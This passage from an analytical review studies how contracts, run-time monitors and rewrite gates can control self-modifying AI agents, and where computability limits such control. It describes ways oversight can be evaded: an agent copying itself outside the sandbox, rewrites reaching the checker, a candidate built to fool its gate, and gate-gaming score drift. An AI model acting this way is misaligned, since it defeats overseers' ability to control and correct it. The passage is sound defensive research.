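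The comparison slightly overstates the advantage of their method, because a monitor that keeps a running total, like the one David and colleagues describe, would also allow 900, 500 and 500. For a plain budget, then, requiring a proof gives the agent no more freedom than keeping a running total.

Another of their examples, an agent that runs cloud jobs within a budget B, shows the difference more clearly. The clause includes the inequality b + r·h ≤ B, where b is the bill so far, r is the highest rate at which the running jobs can add to it, and h is the time needed to shut them down. Suppose the budget is 100 euros, the bill is 60, the jobs cost up to 2 euros a minute and shutdown takes up to 10 minutes. The clause holds because 60 + 2·10 = 80. Adding jobs that raise the rate to 5 euros a minute would bring the sum to 110, so no proof exists for that action. A monitor that checked only the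 bill would let the jobs start, because 60 euros is within the budget.

A short program could check this inequality too. Finding the right inequality is harder, and the proof requirement helps only partly. Before the contract starts, the Airlock requires evidence that the control routine can keep the clauses true from any state in which they hold. An author who wrote only b ≤ B could not supply it, because with 99 euros on the bill and jobs still running, even an immediate shutdown might overspend. The requirement exposes the mistake before any work begins, but the author still has to find the stronger clause.

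Ciliberto and colleagues also prove that, given the tool models and what the agent can see, any safe rule admits only calls whose obligations are true. The obligation is therefore a sound and complete test of a single call, relative to the models. For some contracts, however, no program can decide every obligation, so any safe rule that a program can evaluate must refuse some calls that a proof could justify. An agent that fails to find a proof cannot make the call, even if it would have been harmless.

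### What takes the place of trust in the agent

The main theorem of Ciliberto and colleagues covers every agent and every sequence of requests and proofs. From the moment the contract starts until it closes, the parties have the protection they specified, in the world as well as in the records. The proof is again an induction over successive operations. Apart from a sound checker, a suitable control routine and an Airlock that runs as designed, the theorem needs four assumptions:

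- Coverage: each tool model includes every state that can arise while the tool runs, including failures, half-finished operations and changes that other people cause.
- Fidelity: the recorded state remains a correct description of the world.
- Adequacy: whenever the clauses hold in a correct description, the parties really have the protection they want.
- Isolation: the agent can affect the world only through calls that the Airlock runs.

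These claims, some of which are hard to establish, are about hotels, banks, software and the people who wrote the contract, not about the agent's honesty or competence.

Fidelity depends partly on when the ledger records spending. A ledger that waited for receipts would lag behind the real charges. In Ciliberto and colleagues' payment design, the Airlock records the maximum charge before it asks the payment provider to authorise it, and keeps the entry even if the request times out. If the provider never charges more than it has authorised, real spending cannot exceed the ledger total, which the clause caps at 2,000 euros. Fidelity also depends on what each record means. If the hotel cancels on Tuesday, "the hotel is holding this room" becomes false, but "the hotel confirmed this booking on Monday" remains true. If the contract pays on the second kind of record, the agency may collect its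 fee although the family has nowhere to stay.

Whoever writes the contract has to make sure it is adequate. The published travel contract requires a booked hotel for each of the three nights but doesn't specify a location, so the agency could book three good hotels in three different countries, satisfy the contract and collect its fee. Ciliberto and colleagues give a similar example of a flight and a hotel whose dates do not match.

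The proof for the rating clause establishes only that the ledger contains an 8, so the family's comfort depends on a language model's judgment. When the agent asks again about the agency's partner hotel, which scored 5, it gets the same answer, because the Airlock has recorded the verdict for that hotel and evidence. But different photographs might produce a different score, and a hotel could write its description to raise its score. Ciliberto and colleagues recommend that the parties keep the evidence fixed and limit repeat attempts. Even then, anyone relying on the clause to ensure that the hotels are good has to include a language model in the trusted base.

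### A valid proof from a false model

Suppose the family's payment account shows 1,400 euros spent, and the agent wants to book the last night for 600. In the model of the booking tool, a booking raises the account total by at most the stated price. The agent proves that the total cannot exceed 1,400 + 600 = 2,000 euros, the checker accepts the proof, and the booking goes ahead. The hotel then adds a city tax of 30 euros, and the account shows 2,030.

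Every step of the proof is correct, but it shows only that the clauses hold in the states the model allows, and 2,030 is not one of them. If the model had included the tax, the obligation would have been false and the agent would have had to find a cheaper room. A better checker or a more honest agent would have made no difference.

The error could also go unnoticed. If the Airlock relied on its own ledger, which recorded only the stated price, the total would be exactly 2,000 euros. The clause would appear to hold, and an auditor who rechecked every proof in the Airlock's log would find nothing wrong. A payment card that declines any charge above the authorised amount would prevent the overspending, though the family might then lose the room.

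Ciliberto and colleagues cite B. C. Smith's 1985 examination of what it means to call a program correct, which observed that a proof relates a system to a model but never relates the model to the world. They also cite a study by Fonseca and colleagues (2017) of formally verified distributed systems, which still failed because of faults in the specifications and in the connections to unverified components. They therefore ask the parties to list every remaining assumption, with the evidence for it and the name of whoever is responsible for it. In the travel contract, that list would include the hotel's promise that its price covers all fees. An auditor can use the list to decide what to check, but an assumption may be false even if someone has signed for it.

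### An agent that has rewritten itself

Ciliberto and colleagues do not discuss self-modification, so applying their guarantee to a self-modifying agent is an inference. Their definitions support that inference fairly well. They define the agent as every process that runs for it, including the model, the code that drives it and any process these start. They also remark that replacing the acting model, or the program that finds its proofs, does not change the standard for accepting a request.

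Suppose the travel agent rewrites its planner after booking Aurora. The new planner is a process started by the old one, so it is still part of the agent. Its requests continue the old planner's sequence, as they would under the monitor of David and colleagues, and it must prove that its next booking fits within the remaining 1,100 euros. If the rewrite has made the agent worse at finding proofs, the agent will achieve less, and the family will get its escrow back at the deadline.

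A proof about a booking still holds after the agent rewrites itself, because it is about the booking tool and the contract, which the rewrite does not change. A proof in Necula's original scheme is about the code, so it would no longer apply after the first edit.

The broad definition of the agent also makes isolation harder to achieve. If the agent copies itself to a rented server with its own internet connection, the copy counts as part of the agent, so the isolation assumption is false and the theorem no longer applies to the original or the copy. The theorem also stops applying if a rewrite reaches the Airlock, the checker or the tools' own code. The definition determines what the sandbox must contain, but the sandbox's builders still have to prevent such copies and rewrites.

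Some forms of self-modification require the agent to send data outside the sandbox. An agent that retrained its own model on an outside service would have to send training examples there, and these might include the family's itinerary. Ciliberto and colleagues raise the same concern about ordinary use of a model that runs on another company's computers, since that company receives whatever the agent sends to the model. The parties have to decide whether the company is an acceptable recipient.

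A rewritten agent may also need abilities that the contract does not provide for. New code that only compares prices can run inside the sandbox without permission, but the Airlock will block a new tool that contacts airlines, because the tool isn't on the contract's list and has no model. Somebody must first write the model and show that it covers everything the tool can do, which in practice means a new contract. The present theory deals with one agent under one contract, so it doesn't cover successors that work under contracts of their own. Ciliberto and colleagues leave subcontracts and agents that share resources to a second paper.

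### What it costs

Someone has to write the clauses, the tool models, the control routine and an account of what each record means, and prove that they fit together. Ciliberto and colleagues want to spread this work over many contracts. A company that builds a payment tool would supply a model of it and the supporting proofs, which other contracts could reuse. Anyone combining two of these packages must also check that neither interferes with the other. For example, a merchant may charge for an earlier purchase while the agent is booking a hotel, and the combined model must allow for that.

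For future work, Ciliberto and colleagues also suggest that language models could draft clauses from a plain description, then look for outcomes that obey the clauses but nobody would want, such as a flight and a hotel on different dates. The people signing the contract could then correct it before it took effect. The paper does not include a test of this idea.

The other difficulty is finding the proofs. Necula's producer proves a program safe once, and the recipient can then run it repeatedly, whereas the travel agent needs a new proof for every booking. Each proof in the published travel session fits on one line, but Ciliberto and colleagues describe these scripts as schematic. They expect Lean's existing automation to handle simple arithmetic and short lists of cases, and specialised AI provers to attempt the rest. No general procedure can settle every obligation, and even when a proof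 exists, the request may expire before the agent finds it. The agent then does nothing, which protects the family's money but leaves the hotel unbooked.

Ciliberto and colleagues have published a preprint, code and a Lean version of their proofs, but no figures for how much effort it takes to write a contract, how long it takes to find a proof, or what share of tasks an agent completes under the scheme. Xiao and colleagues report some results of that kind for the simpler monitor they tested. If a running total can enforce a rule, there is so far little reason to require proofs as well.

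Ciliberto and colleagues say a fair trial would have to test whether contracts capture what people meant, whether agents find proofs before their requests expire, and whether the whole system does useful work at an acceptable cost compared with other safeguards. It would also have to report completed tasks alongside violations and refusals.

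## The argument that no certificate outlasts the next rewrite

The monitor of David and colleagues and the Airlock of Ciliberto and colleagues check one action at a time, so neither predicts what the agent will try next. Before running a new tool or a new version of the agent, an operator might want to know that it will never attempt anything the contract forbids. Computability theory, the mathematical study of what programs can compute, limits how far any auditor can promise this. Gumbau Mezquita concludes from those limits that only a system that has stopped changing can hold a lasting certificate, but they don't justify a conclusion that strong.

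### Why no program can approve every new tool

Suppose the office agent's contract forbids payments to one blocked account. The agent writes itself a new tool, and the auditor wants to know whether the tool could ever make such a payment. If the tool is ten lines long and only sorts e-mails, the auditor can read it and rule that out. Finding a method that gives the right answer for every tool is much harder.

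One example is a tool that checks whether each even number from 4 upwards is the sum of two primes, and pays 10 euros to the blocked account if it finds one that isn't. The code is short and the auditor can read all of it. But to say whether the tool will ever pay, the auditor has to know whether Goldbach's conjecture is true, and that conjecture, posed in 1742, went unproved for more than two and a half centuries.

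David and colleagues describe a general version of this tool. Let M be any program and x any input to it. The tool T_x does the following:

1. It ignores whatever input the agent gives it.
2. It simulates M running on x.
3. If the simulation finishes, it attempts the forbidden payment.

T_x attempts the payment exactly when M halts on x, meaning that M finishes instead of running forever. Suppose an auditor had a checker, a program that could always tell whether a tool will ever attempt a forbidden payment. The auditor could then find out whether any given program halts by building the matching tool and running the checker on it.

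Turing showed in 1936 that no program can always tell whether another program halts. Suppose a program H could. Somebody could then write a program D that runs H on D's own text, loops forever if H predicts that D will halt, and halts if H predicts that D will run forever. H is wrong about D either way, so neither H nor the auditor's program can exist.

D needs access to its own text, and Kleene's recursion theorem guarantees that programs with this access exist. The preprint *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Yuan and Zhang, 2026) uses the same theorem to construct programs that simulate their own source code and then modify it. It also proves that no algorithm can decide in general whether such a modification is an improvement.

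Rice's theorem (1953) extends the result to almost every question about behaviour. A program's behaviour here is the function it computes from inputs to outputs, which is undefined for any input on which the program never finishes. A property P is a set of behaviours, and it is non-trivial if some programs have it and others lack it. For any non-trivial P, no algorithm can decide for every program whether its behaviour belongs to P.

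The proof uses the same trick as T_x. Suppose that a program that never produces any output lacks P, and let q be a program that has P. A new program first simulates M on x and, if the simulation finishes, behaves exactly like q. This program has P exactly when M halts on x, so an algorithm that decided P would also decide halting. If the silent program has P, the same argument works with a q that lacks it. The clause about the blocked account falls under this second case, since a tool that does nothing obeys it.

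Rice's theorem rules out a single method that correctly judges what every tool does, but it does not show that any particular tool is impossible to assess. It also does not cover properties of a program's text, so an auditor can easily check that a tool is under 100 lines long.

David and colleagues apply the argument to agents that acquire new tools while they work. They conclude that no procedure can decide, before an arbitrary tool is admitted, whether the tool will ever attempt a forbidden effect. The Lean version of this theorem assumes the link to an undecidable problem, so the part about T_x is argued only in prose. Even a procedure that could predict every forbidden attempt would not be enough, because a tool that never attempts a forbidden effect may still overspend or contact a target outside the contract's scope.

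An agent keeps receiving new input and normally responds to each item in finite time, so it isn't quite the kind of program that Rice's theorem describes. *Impossibility Results for the Online Verification of Ethical and Legal Behaviour* (van Leeuwen and Wiedermann, 2021) proves a similar theorem for robots, which work the same way. Even if an observer can inspect a robot's program and watch its interactions, no deterministic method can tell the observer, for every robot, whether it will always follow a given set of rules. The result extends to robots with bounded memory, although it depends on detailed assumptions, such as that robots can read some of each other's internal state. The trick behind T_x also adapts easily, since an agent could answer every message promptly, run one more step of the simulation each time, and pay the blocked account if the simulation ever finished.

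### Self-modification as a map from programs to programs

Gumbau Mezquita applies Rice's theorem to the rewriting itself. Each program has a number, and φ_x denotes the behaviour of program x. A rule Φ takes a program's number and returns the number of its next version, so an agent that starts as x₀ becomes x₁ = Φ(x₀), then x₂ = Φ(x₁), and so on. Φ must be computable and produce a successor for every program. The main theorem also requires that programs that behave alike have successors that behave alike.

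Because of that last condition, the theorem does not cover many realistic forms of self-modification. An agent that edits its own source code works on the text, so two programs that behave the same but are written differently may well have different successors.

Say that Φ preserves P at x if program x and its successor both have P or both lack it. Gumbau Mezquita proves that no algorithm can decide, for every x, whether Φ preserves P at x, provided that two conditions hold:

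- The program that never produces any output lacks P, and so does its successor.
- At least one program that has P has a successor that lacks it.

Let Q be the property that Φ preserves P at x. Q depends only on the behaviour of x. The silent program has Q because it and its successor both lack P, while the program in the second condition lacks Q. Q is therefore a non-trivial property of behaviour, so by Rice's theorem it is undecidable.

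This proof is correct, but it defines preservation in a way that is strange for an auditor. If P is safety, Φ counts as preserving P for a program that is unsafe both before and after the rewrite. The auditor of the office agent knows that Monday's version is safe and wants to know whether Tuesday's will be.

### From the theorem to the next rewrite

Gumbau Mezquita claims to answer that question in a corollary, which states that, under the theorem's conditions, no algorithm can take a program known to have P and decide whether its successor will have P. Gumbau Mezquita argues that such an algorithm would also decide preservation, which the theorem has shown to be impossible.

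That doesn't follow. The algorithm in the corollary only has to be right about programs that have P, but an algorithm for preservation has to be right about all programs, including those for which nobody knows whether P holds, and finding that out may be the whole difficulty.

The preprint's own example shows the gap. P is totality, which means that a program answers every input. The rule Φ keeps a program's answer to the input 0 and discards all its other answers, so the successor answers at most that one input.

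| Present version | Total? | Its successor | Total? | Does Φ preserve P? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never answers | No | Never answers | No | Yes |
| Returns its input unchanged | Yes | Answers only 0 | No | No |
| Answers every input except 7 | No | Answers only 0 | No | Yes |

The successor is never total, whatever the present version does, so an auditor asked whether the next version will be total can always correctly answer "no." Preservation is still undecidable in this example, because Φ preserves P exactly when the present version is not total, and no algorithm can decide totality. But the corollary assumes the auditor already knows that the present version is total, and an auditor who knows this can conclude that Φ does not preserve P. Since the example meets all the theorem's conditions, the corollary is false as stated.

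A lasting certificate can be available while the system's behaviour is still changing, contrary to another claim in the corollary. A different rule provides a counterexample. The rule runs the present version on the input 0. If the result is 0, the successor never answers anything. If it is any other number, the successor gives the present version's answer plus one for every input. This rule also meets the theorem's conditions, because the silent program has a silent successor, and so does the program that returns its input unchanged, which is total. If the first program answers 1 to everything, its successors answer 2, then 3, then 4, and so on. The behaviour changes at every step, yet a simple induction proves that every version is total.

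Gumbau Mezquita calls a system that has stopped changing in this sense narrow rather than general. By that standard, a language model with fixed weights would be narrow no matter how many subjects it could handle.

The contrast between a fixed system and a changing one also depends on where the auditor draws the boundary. In the preprint's model, Φ is separate from the program whose behaviour the auditor certifies. A real agent usually contains its own rewriting procedure, so the agent and the procedure form a single program that turns everything it has received so far into its next action. A certificate for that larger program would also cover Tuesday's version, because the rewrite of Monday's version is part of the program's behaviour. Rice's theorem rules out a general method for issuing such certificates, as it does for any other program, but the rewriting doesn't add a new impossibility.

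### The limit that remains

A perfect gate is still impossible, even though the corollary contains a mistake. Suppose Monday's version of the office agent, p, contains no payment code, so the auditor knows that it cannot pay the blocked account. Overnight, p proposes a successor, q_x, that does the same work but also simulates M on x in the background and tries to pay the blocked account if the simulation finishes.

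In the notation of Moser and colleagues, the gate must compute V(p, q_x), where q_x is the proposed successor. A gate that always gave the right answer would decide whether M halts on x, which no program can do for every M and x. Knowing that p is safe doesn't help, because p is the same program whichever M and x the successor contains. So if an agent may propose any program as its successor, no gate that always returns a verdict can be both sound and complete for a non-trivial property of behaviour. The same limit applies to a rewriting rule that installs whatever program the present version has stored, so the corollary does hold for some rules.

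Every gate of this kind must therefore sometimes give a wrong answer or no answer. An auditor who cares most about safety will choose one that rejects some harmless successors. But the auditor may still be able to certify a particular successor, and this may take only a few minutes if the only change is a new table of supplier addresses.

Gumbau Mezquita is right that a certificate for one version of an agent doesn't automatically extend to the next, and that the auditor must generally repeat the work, while an agent that doesn't wait runs unchecked. Repeating the work may take little effort or a lot, and for some successors it may never succeed. Rice's theorem doesn't establish how often each of these happens.

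Gumbau Mezquita discusses a 2025 proposal by Melo and colleagues to restrict AI systems to machines that are guaranteed to halt. Real computers have finite memory, so an auditor could in principle check any one machine by going through all its states. But even 1,000 bytes of memory can be in 2^8,000 different states, far too many to list. According to the preprint, checking a single finite system can also be PSPACE-hard, or at least as hard as any problem that a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory. No fast general method is known for such problems.

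The preprint also uses Trakhtenbrot's 1950 theorem that no algorithm can decide whether an arbitrary logical statement is true in every finite structure. Gumbau Mezquita infers that no guarantee can cover every possible hardware configuration. An operator who caps the office agent's memory doesn't need a guarantee that broad, since there is then only one finite machine to consider. The obstacle is then how much computation the check takes, which depends on how the program is written. Necula's proof about a loop that adds up a list, for example, covers lists of every length without going through them one by one.

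### Supervisors that need supervisors

If no simple checker can assess every successor, a more capable AI system might do it, with a third system watching the second. Gumbau Mezquita connects this idea with research on scalable oversight, or how people or weaker AI systems can oversee stronger ones. In the preprint, Gumbau Mezquita argues that a supervisor will be either too weak to notice violations or too powerful to certify.

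A weak supervisor tests the agent on only some of its possible inputs. If a rewrite changes only the agent's response to an input the supervisor never tries, the supervisor will see no difference. For instance, if the supervisor tests the office agent only on invoices in euros, a rewrite could make the agent pay the blocked account whenever an invoice arrives in Swiss francs.

A supervisor that can represent everything the agent might do must be a general-purpose program too. The preprint's theorem then assumes that each supervisor also rewrites itself, under a rule that can destroy the property in question. The persistence theorem therefore applies to every supervisor in the chain, and however many are added, nobody has certified the top one.

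The argument assumes that supervisors rewrite themselves, which an operator can usually avoid. Gumbau Mezquita argues that a supervisor needs the agent's expressive power, meaning the ability to carry out any computation, but a supervisor can have that power without being able to change its own code. An interpreter for an ordinary programming language, for example, can run any program the agent writes in that language, and it stays the same until somebody installs an update. A supervisor with fixed code is static by the preprint's definition, so the persistence theorem does not apply to it. Rice's theorem still prevents it from being right about every program, but it does not need an endless series of further supervisors.

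The assumption is more reasonable if the supervisor is itself a language-model agent whose memory changes from day to day. An operator who uses such a supervisor should expect to audit it as well.

Expressive power also has little to do with intelligence, and a monitor does not have to match the agent in either. A 2,000-euro limit on a payment card stops a thief from spending more than that, even if the thief is much cleverer than the software that adds up the charges. The weak supervisor's blind spot is also less of a problem for a monitor, which does not have to guess which inputs to test. If an invoice in Swiss francs arrives and the agent tries to pay the blocked account, the monitor checks that payment like any other.

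### Why an agent has trouble trusting its successor

An agent that tries to check its own successor faces a further difficulty, which Yudkowsky and Herreshoff described in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle* (2013) and Fallenstein and Soares revisited in *Vingean Reflection* (2015). A "tiling" agent builds successors like itself, which do the same. The *Tiling Agents* entry on LessWrong, an online forum about rationality and AI, defines trust between agents that share the same axioms as being able to prove that a successor's conclusions will be true.

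Suppose agent A takes an action only if it has proved, in a formal theory T that includes arithmetic, that the action is safe. It considers building a faster successor B that follows the same rule and uses the same theory. To approve B, agent A would like to reason as follows:

1. If B takes an action b, then T proves that b is safe.
2. If T proves that b is safe, then b is safe.
3. Therefore every action that B takes is safe.

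The first step follows from B's design. A has to prove the second within T, and Löb's theorem of 1955 limits when it can do so. The theorem states that if T proves "if T proves S, then S is true", then T already proves S. So A can take the second step only for actions that it can already prove safe. It would have to work through B's future decisions in advance, which defeats the purpose of building a faster successor.

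Agent A might look for a theory with an axiom stating that everything the theory proves, including with this axiom, is true. Such a theory would be useless. The axiom implies that if the theory proves 0 = 1, then 0 = 1, so by Löb's theorem the theory would prove 0 = 1. It could then prove any statement, including that every action is safe.

Agent A can avoid the problem by giving B a weaker theory. Let T⁺ be the theory T with an added axiom that whatever T proves is true. The axiom covers only proofs in T, not proofs in T⁺, so the argument about 0 = 1 does not apply to it. If A reasons in T⁺ and B in T, then A can take all three steps. But B must then give its own successor a theory weaker than T, and so on, with each generation able to prove less than the one before.

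An outside auditor is in a better position because it can reason in T⁺ while the agent and its successors keep using T. A single argument then covers every successor that acts only on proofs in T, and no generation has to use a weaker theory than the one before. The auditor doesn't have to prove that T⁺ is trustworthy, because it isn't building another auditor to replace itself.

The auditor has to assume that everything T proves is true. Few people would worry about that if T contained only arithmetic. But a theory that an agent uses to judge payments must also contain claims about payments, such as that a hotel's price includes all taxes, and these claims may be false.

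The auditor must also establish that each successor acts only on proofs in T. This is a question about what a program will do, so Rice's theorem limits any general answer. The Airlock avoids the question by checking each proof itself before it runs the action, whether or not the agent would have followed the rule on its own.

The Löbian obstacle affects only agents that require a proof before they change. Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, a well-known example, rewrites itself only after proving that the rewrite is beneficial. According to Zhang, Yuan and Zhang, practical self-improving systems have replaced such proofs with statistical estimates and benchmark scores. Löb's theorem doesn't block these systems, but their mistakes can accumulate. If each accepted rewrite independently has a 1-in-1,000 chance of being harmful, the chance that 1,000 of them are all harmless is about 37 per cent.

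### What an auditor can still establish

Hamlen, Morrisett and Schneider, in *Computability Classes for Enforcement Mechanisms*, compare two older techniques for controlling untrusted programs, which handle undecidable questions differently. Static analysis accepts or rejects a program before it runs, while monitoring checks it as it runs. The paper shows that static analysis can enforce exactly the decidable properties. For example, it can determine whether a program finishes within 100 steps, but not whether it ever finishes.

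Static analysis can still prevent violations of an undecidable rule by enforcing a stricter one. To ensure that every program eventually finishes, an auditor could accept only those that finish within 100 steps. This check is sound but incomplete, because it rejects harmless programs that need 101 steps. David and colleagues likewise accept that a sound analysis of new tools is possible if it is conservative.

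To prevent payments to the blocked account, the auditor could reject any tool that contains a call to the payment service. This check would reject the Goldbach tool whether or not it would ever have paid, and would accept the tool that sorts e-mails. It would also reject every useful payment tool, so a practical version might allow payments to addresses that are written out in the tool's code and appear on an approved list. For either check to work, the auditor must know every way a tool can make a payment and ensure that the tool cannot generate and run unexamined code.

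Operators can also restrict what an agent may write. If the office agent may change only a table of suppliers and prices, or a short list of steps with no loops, the auditor can often decide every relevant question about the result. Gumbau Mezquita agrees that the persistence theorem need not apply if an operator limits rewriting to a small, fixed set of changes, though the agent then loses some capacity for self-improvement. That loss may be small for an agent that handles invoices and large for one that is supposed to invent better ways of writing software.

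David and colleagues call a rule for changing a system contract-preserving if it turns every safe architecture into another safe one. They show by induction that a system that starts safe and changes only through such rules stays safe after any number of changes. In their worked model, "safe" means only that mediation is switched on. An operator could, for example, let the office agent replace its planner, instructions and tools through a mechanism that has no access to the connection with the monitor. The agent might behave differently after every rewrite, but mediation would remain in place. David and colleagues leave whoever builds the system to prove that each rule is contract-preserving.

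A monitor can enforce a rule without predicting what a program will do. Hamlen and colleagues give the example of a rule that a program must never write to the boot sector, the part of a disk that a computer reads when it starts up. Deciding in advance whether an arbitrary program will obey this rule is as hard as the halting problem, but a monitor can enforce it by intervening when the program is about to write there. Similarly, the monitor for the office agent can let T_x simulate M for as long as the operator will pay for the computing time. If the simulation finishes and T_x proposes the forbidden payment, the monitor denies it.

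Rice's theorem concerns only properties that some programs have and others lack, so it does not conflict with this result. If an agent can act only through a working monitor, the combined system keeps the contract whatever the agent's program is, and the auditor does not need to sort safe agents from unsafe ones. David and colleagues prove that the monitor's check of a single effect is decidable if the individual tests in the contract are decidable and its costs and data flows are computable.

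Static checks are still sometimes preferable to monitoring. Hamlen and colleagues point out that run-time checks usually slow a program down, and that a monitor may detect a problem only after much of the work is done and somebody has to undo it. A static check finds the problem before the program runs. The office agent's operator might use a cautious static check to reject obviously bad tools and rely on the monitor for the rest.

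Hamlen and colleagues also analyse program rewriting, in which the auditor changes an untrusted program before running it. The new program must obey the rule, and if the original already obeyed it, the two must behave equivalently. Rewriting can enforce some rules that no monitor can. For example, a rule might require a program to behave exactly as it would if a certain secret file did not exist. A monitor cannot enforce this because it observes only one run. The auditor can instead alter the program so that every directory listing it requests leaves out the secret file, without needing to find out whether the original would have reacted to the file.

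An auditor could treat each new version of the office agent this way, inserting the necessary restrictions instead of deciding whether to approve the code as written. But restrictions inside the agent's code last only until the agent edits that code again. The auditor would have to process every new version before it ran, or put the restrictions somewhere the agent could not change them.

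## Approving each rewrite before it takes effect

A monitor checks a rewritten agent's actions one at a time, and it can't stop a harmful purchase that the contract allows or repair a planner that no longer works. A gate examines the new version before it runs, when rejecting it means only missing an update. Wu, Yin and colleagues (2025) point out in *Statistical Gödel Machines* that after a bad version has run, an operator can often restore an earlier one but may not recover the resources already spent.

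A gate can also check things that don't appear among the agent's effects. In the Hyperagents experiment, later versions inherited a readable instruction to skip certificate verification. A gate that rejected any change to security checks would have stopped that instruction before any version carrying it ran. But a gate has to stop examining the new version at some point, and its decision has to cover everything that version might do afterwards.

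### Rewriting only after a proof

The strictest form of approval requires a mathematical proof. Schmidhuber proposed this requirement in 2003 as part of the Gödel machine, a program that can rewrite any part of its own code. The machine runs a proof searcher and adopts a rewrite only when the searcher has proved that expected utility is higher with the rewrite than without it. Rejecting a rewrite lets the machine keep searching, so it doesn't adopt a small improvement if waiting for a larger one has higher expected utility.

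If the proof system is sound and its assumptions are true, this gate never accepts a harmful rewrite. Moser and colleagues explain why it must also miss improvements. A program could list every rewrite that has a valid proof by working through all possible proofs in order. For some scores, however, no program can list every real improvement, because showing that the current version scores badly may require showing that it will never produce a certain output. For these scores, the gate must miss infinitely many improvements, because if it missed only finitely many, adding them to the list of provable ones would complete the list.

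According to Wu and colleagues, proofs can account for uncertainty, because the machine's assumptions may include probabilities, but it is hard to model a complex learning system accurately and then prove anything about a change to it. For the office agent, somebody would have to describe how a language model with billions of weights responds to every possible invoice before the searcher could begin.

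Later systems therefore test their rewrites. The Darwin Gödel Machine, named after Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, evaluates each new version by its results on coding tasks. *A Theory of Reliable Self-Evolution for Agent Harnesses* (Cai, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes several other systems that use tests to decide whether to accept a rewrite. One of them accepts a rewrite only if the score rises on at least one of two task sets and falls on neither.

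### A candidate that defeats its own gate

Rice's theorem rules out a perfect gate, and Moser and colleagues construct, for any given gate, a candidate rewrite on which it fails.

They use a very simple score. J(p) is 1 if program p, given the input 0, stops and outputs 1. Otherwise J(p) is 0. Let the current agent p be a program that outputs 0, so J(p) = 0, and suppose that a gate V is both sound and complete. The candidate q does the following on input 0:

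1. It computes V(p, q), the gate's verdict on q itself.
2. If the verdict is 1 (accept), it outputs 0.
3. If the verdict is 0 (reject), it outputs 1.

As in the proof about halting programs, Kleene's recursion theorem lets q refer to its own text. The gate is then wrong whatever it decides:

- If V(p, q) = 1, then q outputs 0 and J(q) = 0. The gate has accepted a program that is no better than p, so it is not sound.
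- If V(p, q) = 0, then q outputs 1 and J(q) = 1. The gate has rejected a real improvement, so it is not complete.

The proof requires only that the score depend on what a program does, not on how its text is written, and that some programs score higher than others. Compliance with a contract meets both conditions, but an auditor has to ask whether q complies, regardless of p, rather than whether q improves on p. If compliant agents score 1 and all others score 0, no rewrite can improve on an agent that already complies, so a gate that rejected every rewrite of that agent would be sound and complete.

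Let V(p, q) = 1 mean that the gate accepts q as compliant. If the gate accepts q, then q pays the blocked account, so the gate has approved a violator. If the gate rejects q, then q sorts invoices and pays nobody, so the gate has rejected a harmless program.

An agent doesn't need the gate's source code to get close to this. According to Moser and colleagues, it can also learn what the gate lets through by asking the reviewer, watching which proposals pass, or reading the reviewer's comments. Hiding the gate's code makes the bad candidate harder to find but doesn't eliminate it.

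Randomness doesn't help either. Suppose a gate flips ten coins and gives the wrong verdict with probability at most 1/3 for every pair of programs. A deterministic program could run the gate on all 1,024 sequences of flips and accept if at least half lead to acceptance. That program would always be right, which the proof has just ruled out. The same simulation works for any randomised gate that halts on every sequence of flips.

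A weaker requirement also fails, in which a program, the searcher, looks through the agent's proposals and returns one improvement if there is one. Suppose the first proposal outputs 0 if the searcher picks it and 1 otherwise, and all the others are copies of p. The searcher either picks the first proposal, which is then no better than p, or misses the only improvement on the list.

A gate can still be sound if it rejects q along with everything else it cannot analyse, including some good changes. *Harness-Aware Self-Evolving* (2026) describes a working system like this, which lets an agent edit only listed components of its harness. The paper lists as a limitation that such rules can block useful changes that go deeper. The gate also has to examine the individual changes in each update, because a single accepted update may alter several components at once (*Compositional Safety Failures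 in Harness Evolution*, 2026).

The theorems don't apply to a gate that consults a person, though they give no reason to think the person will judge correctly.

### What limited tests can guarantee

Practical gates set time limits, and Moser and colleagues show that such limits restore a narrower guarantee. Their gate considers at most B proposals, limits the time the agent may take to produce each one, and runs each candidate for at most T steps. It returns the first candidate that beats the current version. This procedure always finishes. If "improvement" means a higher bounded score, which counts only what a program does within T steps, the gate never returns a false improvement and always finds a real one when the B proposals include one.

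The self-referential candidate no longer works under these limits, because it would have to run the gate to compute the verdict on itself. Since the gate runs each candidate for up to T steps, it takes more than T steps in total, and the candidate runs out of time before it can use the verdict.

Moser and colleagues extend the result to agents that interact with an environment, provided the numbers of actions, observations and steps are finite and the gate can calculate every probability exactly. The calculation may still be infeasible. With ten possible observations at each of 20 steps, there are up to 10^20 histories to evaluate.

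For the office agent, a bounded compliance test shows that the new version made no forbidden payment in the first T steps on the tested inputs. A version that waits until step T + 1 to make a forbidden payment would pass.

### When the measured score rises and the true score falls

Repeated updates can go wrong even if nobody is trying to get a bad rewrite past the gate. Moser and colleagues construct a chain of rewrites in which each one raises the bounded score and lowers the true one. Suppose the test is ten invoices, with a time limit of one minute each. The original agent handles all ten correctly but takes slightly more than a minute on each, so its measured score is 0. Each rewrite brings one more invoice under the time limit but causes the agent to get another one wrong.

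| Version | Correct within the limit | Correct but too slow | Wrong | Measured score | True score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| 1 | 1 | 8 | 1 | 1 | 9 |
| 2 | 2 | 6 | 2 | 2 | 8 |
| 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 | 3 | 7 |
| 4 | 4 | 2 | 4 | 4 | 6 |
| 5 | 5 | 0 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

The gate accepts all five rewrites, and each decision is correct by the gate's own measure, but the company ends up with an agent that gets half its invoices wrong. The same could happen to compliance if the gate counted only the situations in which an agent showed, within the time limit, that it kept the contract.

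A longer time limit reveals the loss. If the operator retested version 1 with two minutes per invoice, it would score 9 against the original's 10. Moser and colleagues suggest keeping the limit short for routine decisions and occasionally retesting with a longer one. They don't establish how fast the true score could fall if the agent learned when the longer tests take place.

This constructed chain shows that drift is possible, but not how common it is. Drift can also happen in other ways. *Self-Evolving Agent Harness* (2026) observes that methods which select revisions by measured performance can accept ones that overfit the tests or lose earlier abilities. Wu and colleagues also cite work by Feng, Emerson and Simon (2021) on medical device software, where approving each version because it is not much worse than the last can lead to a gradual decline known as "bio-creep". If every accepted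 rewrite kept 99.5 per cent of the previous version's performance, 100 rewrites would leave about 61 per cent of the original performance.

### Small errors over a million rewrites

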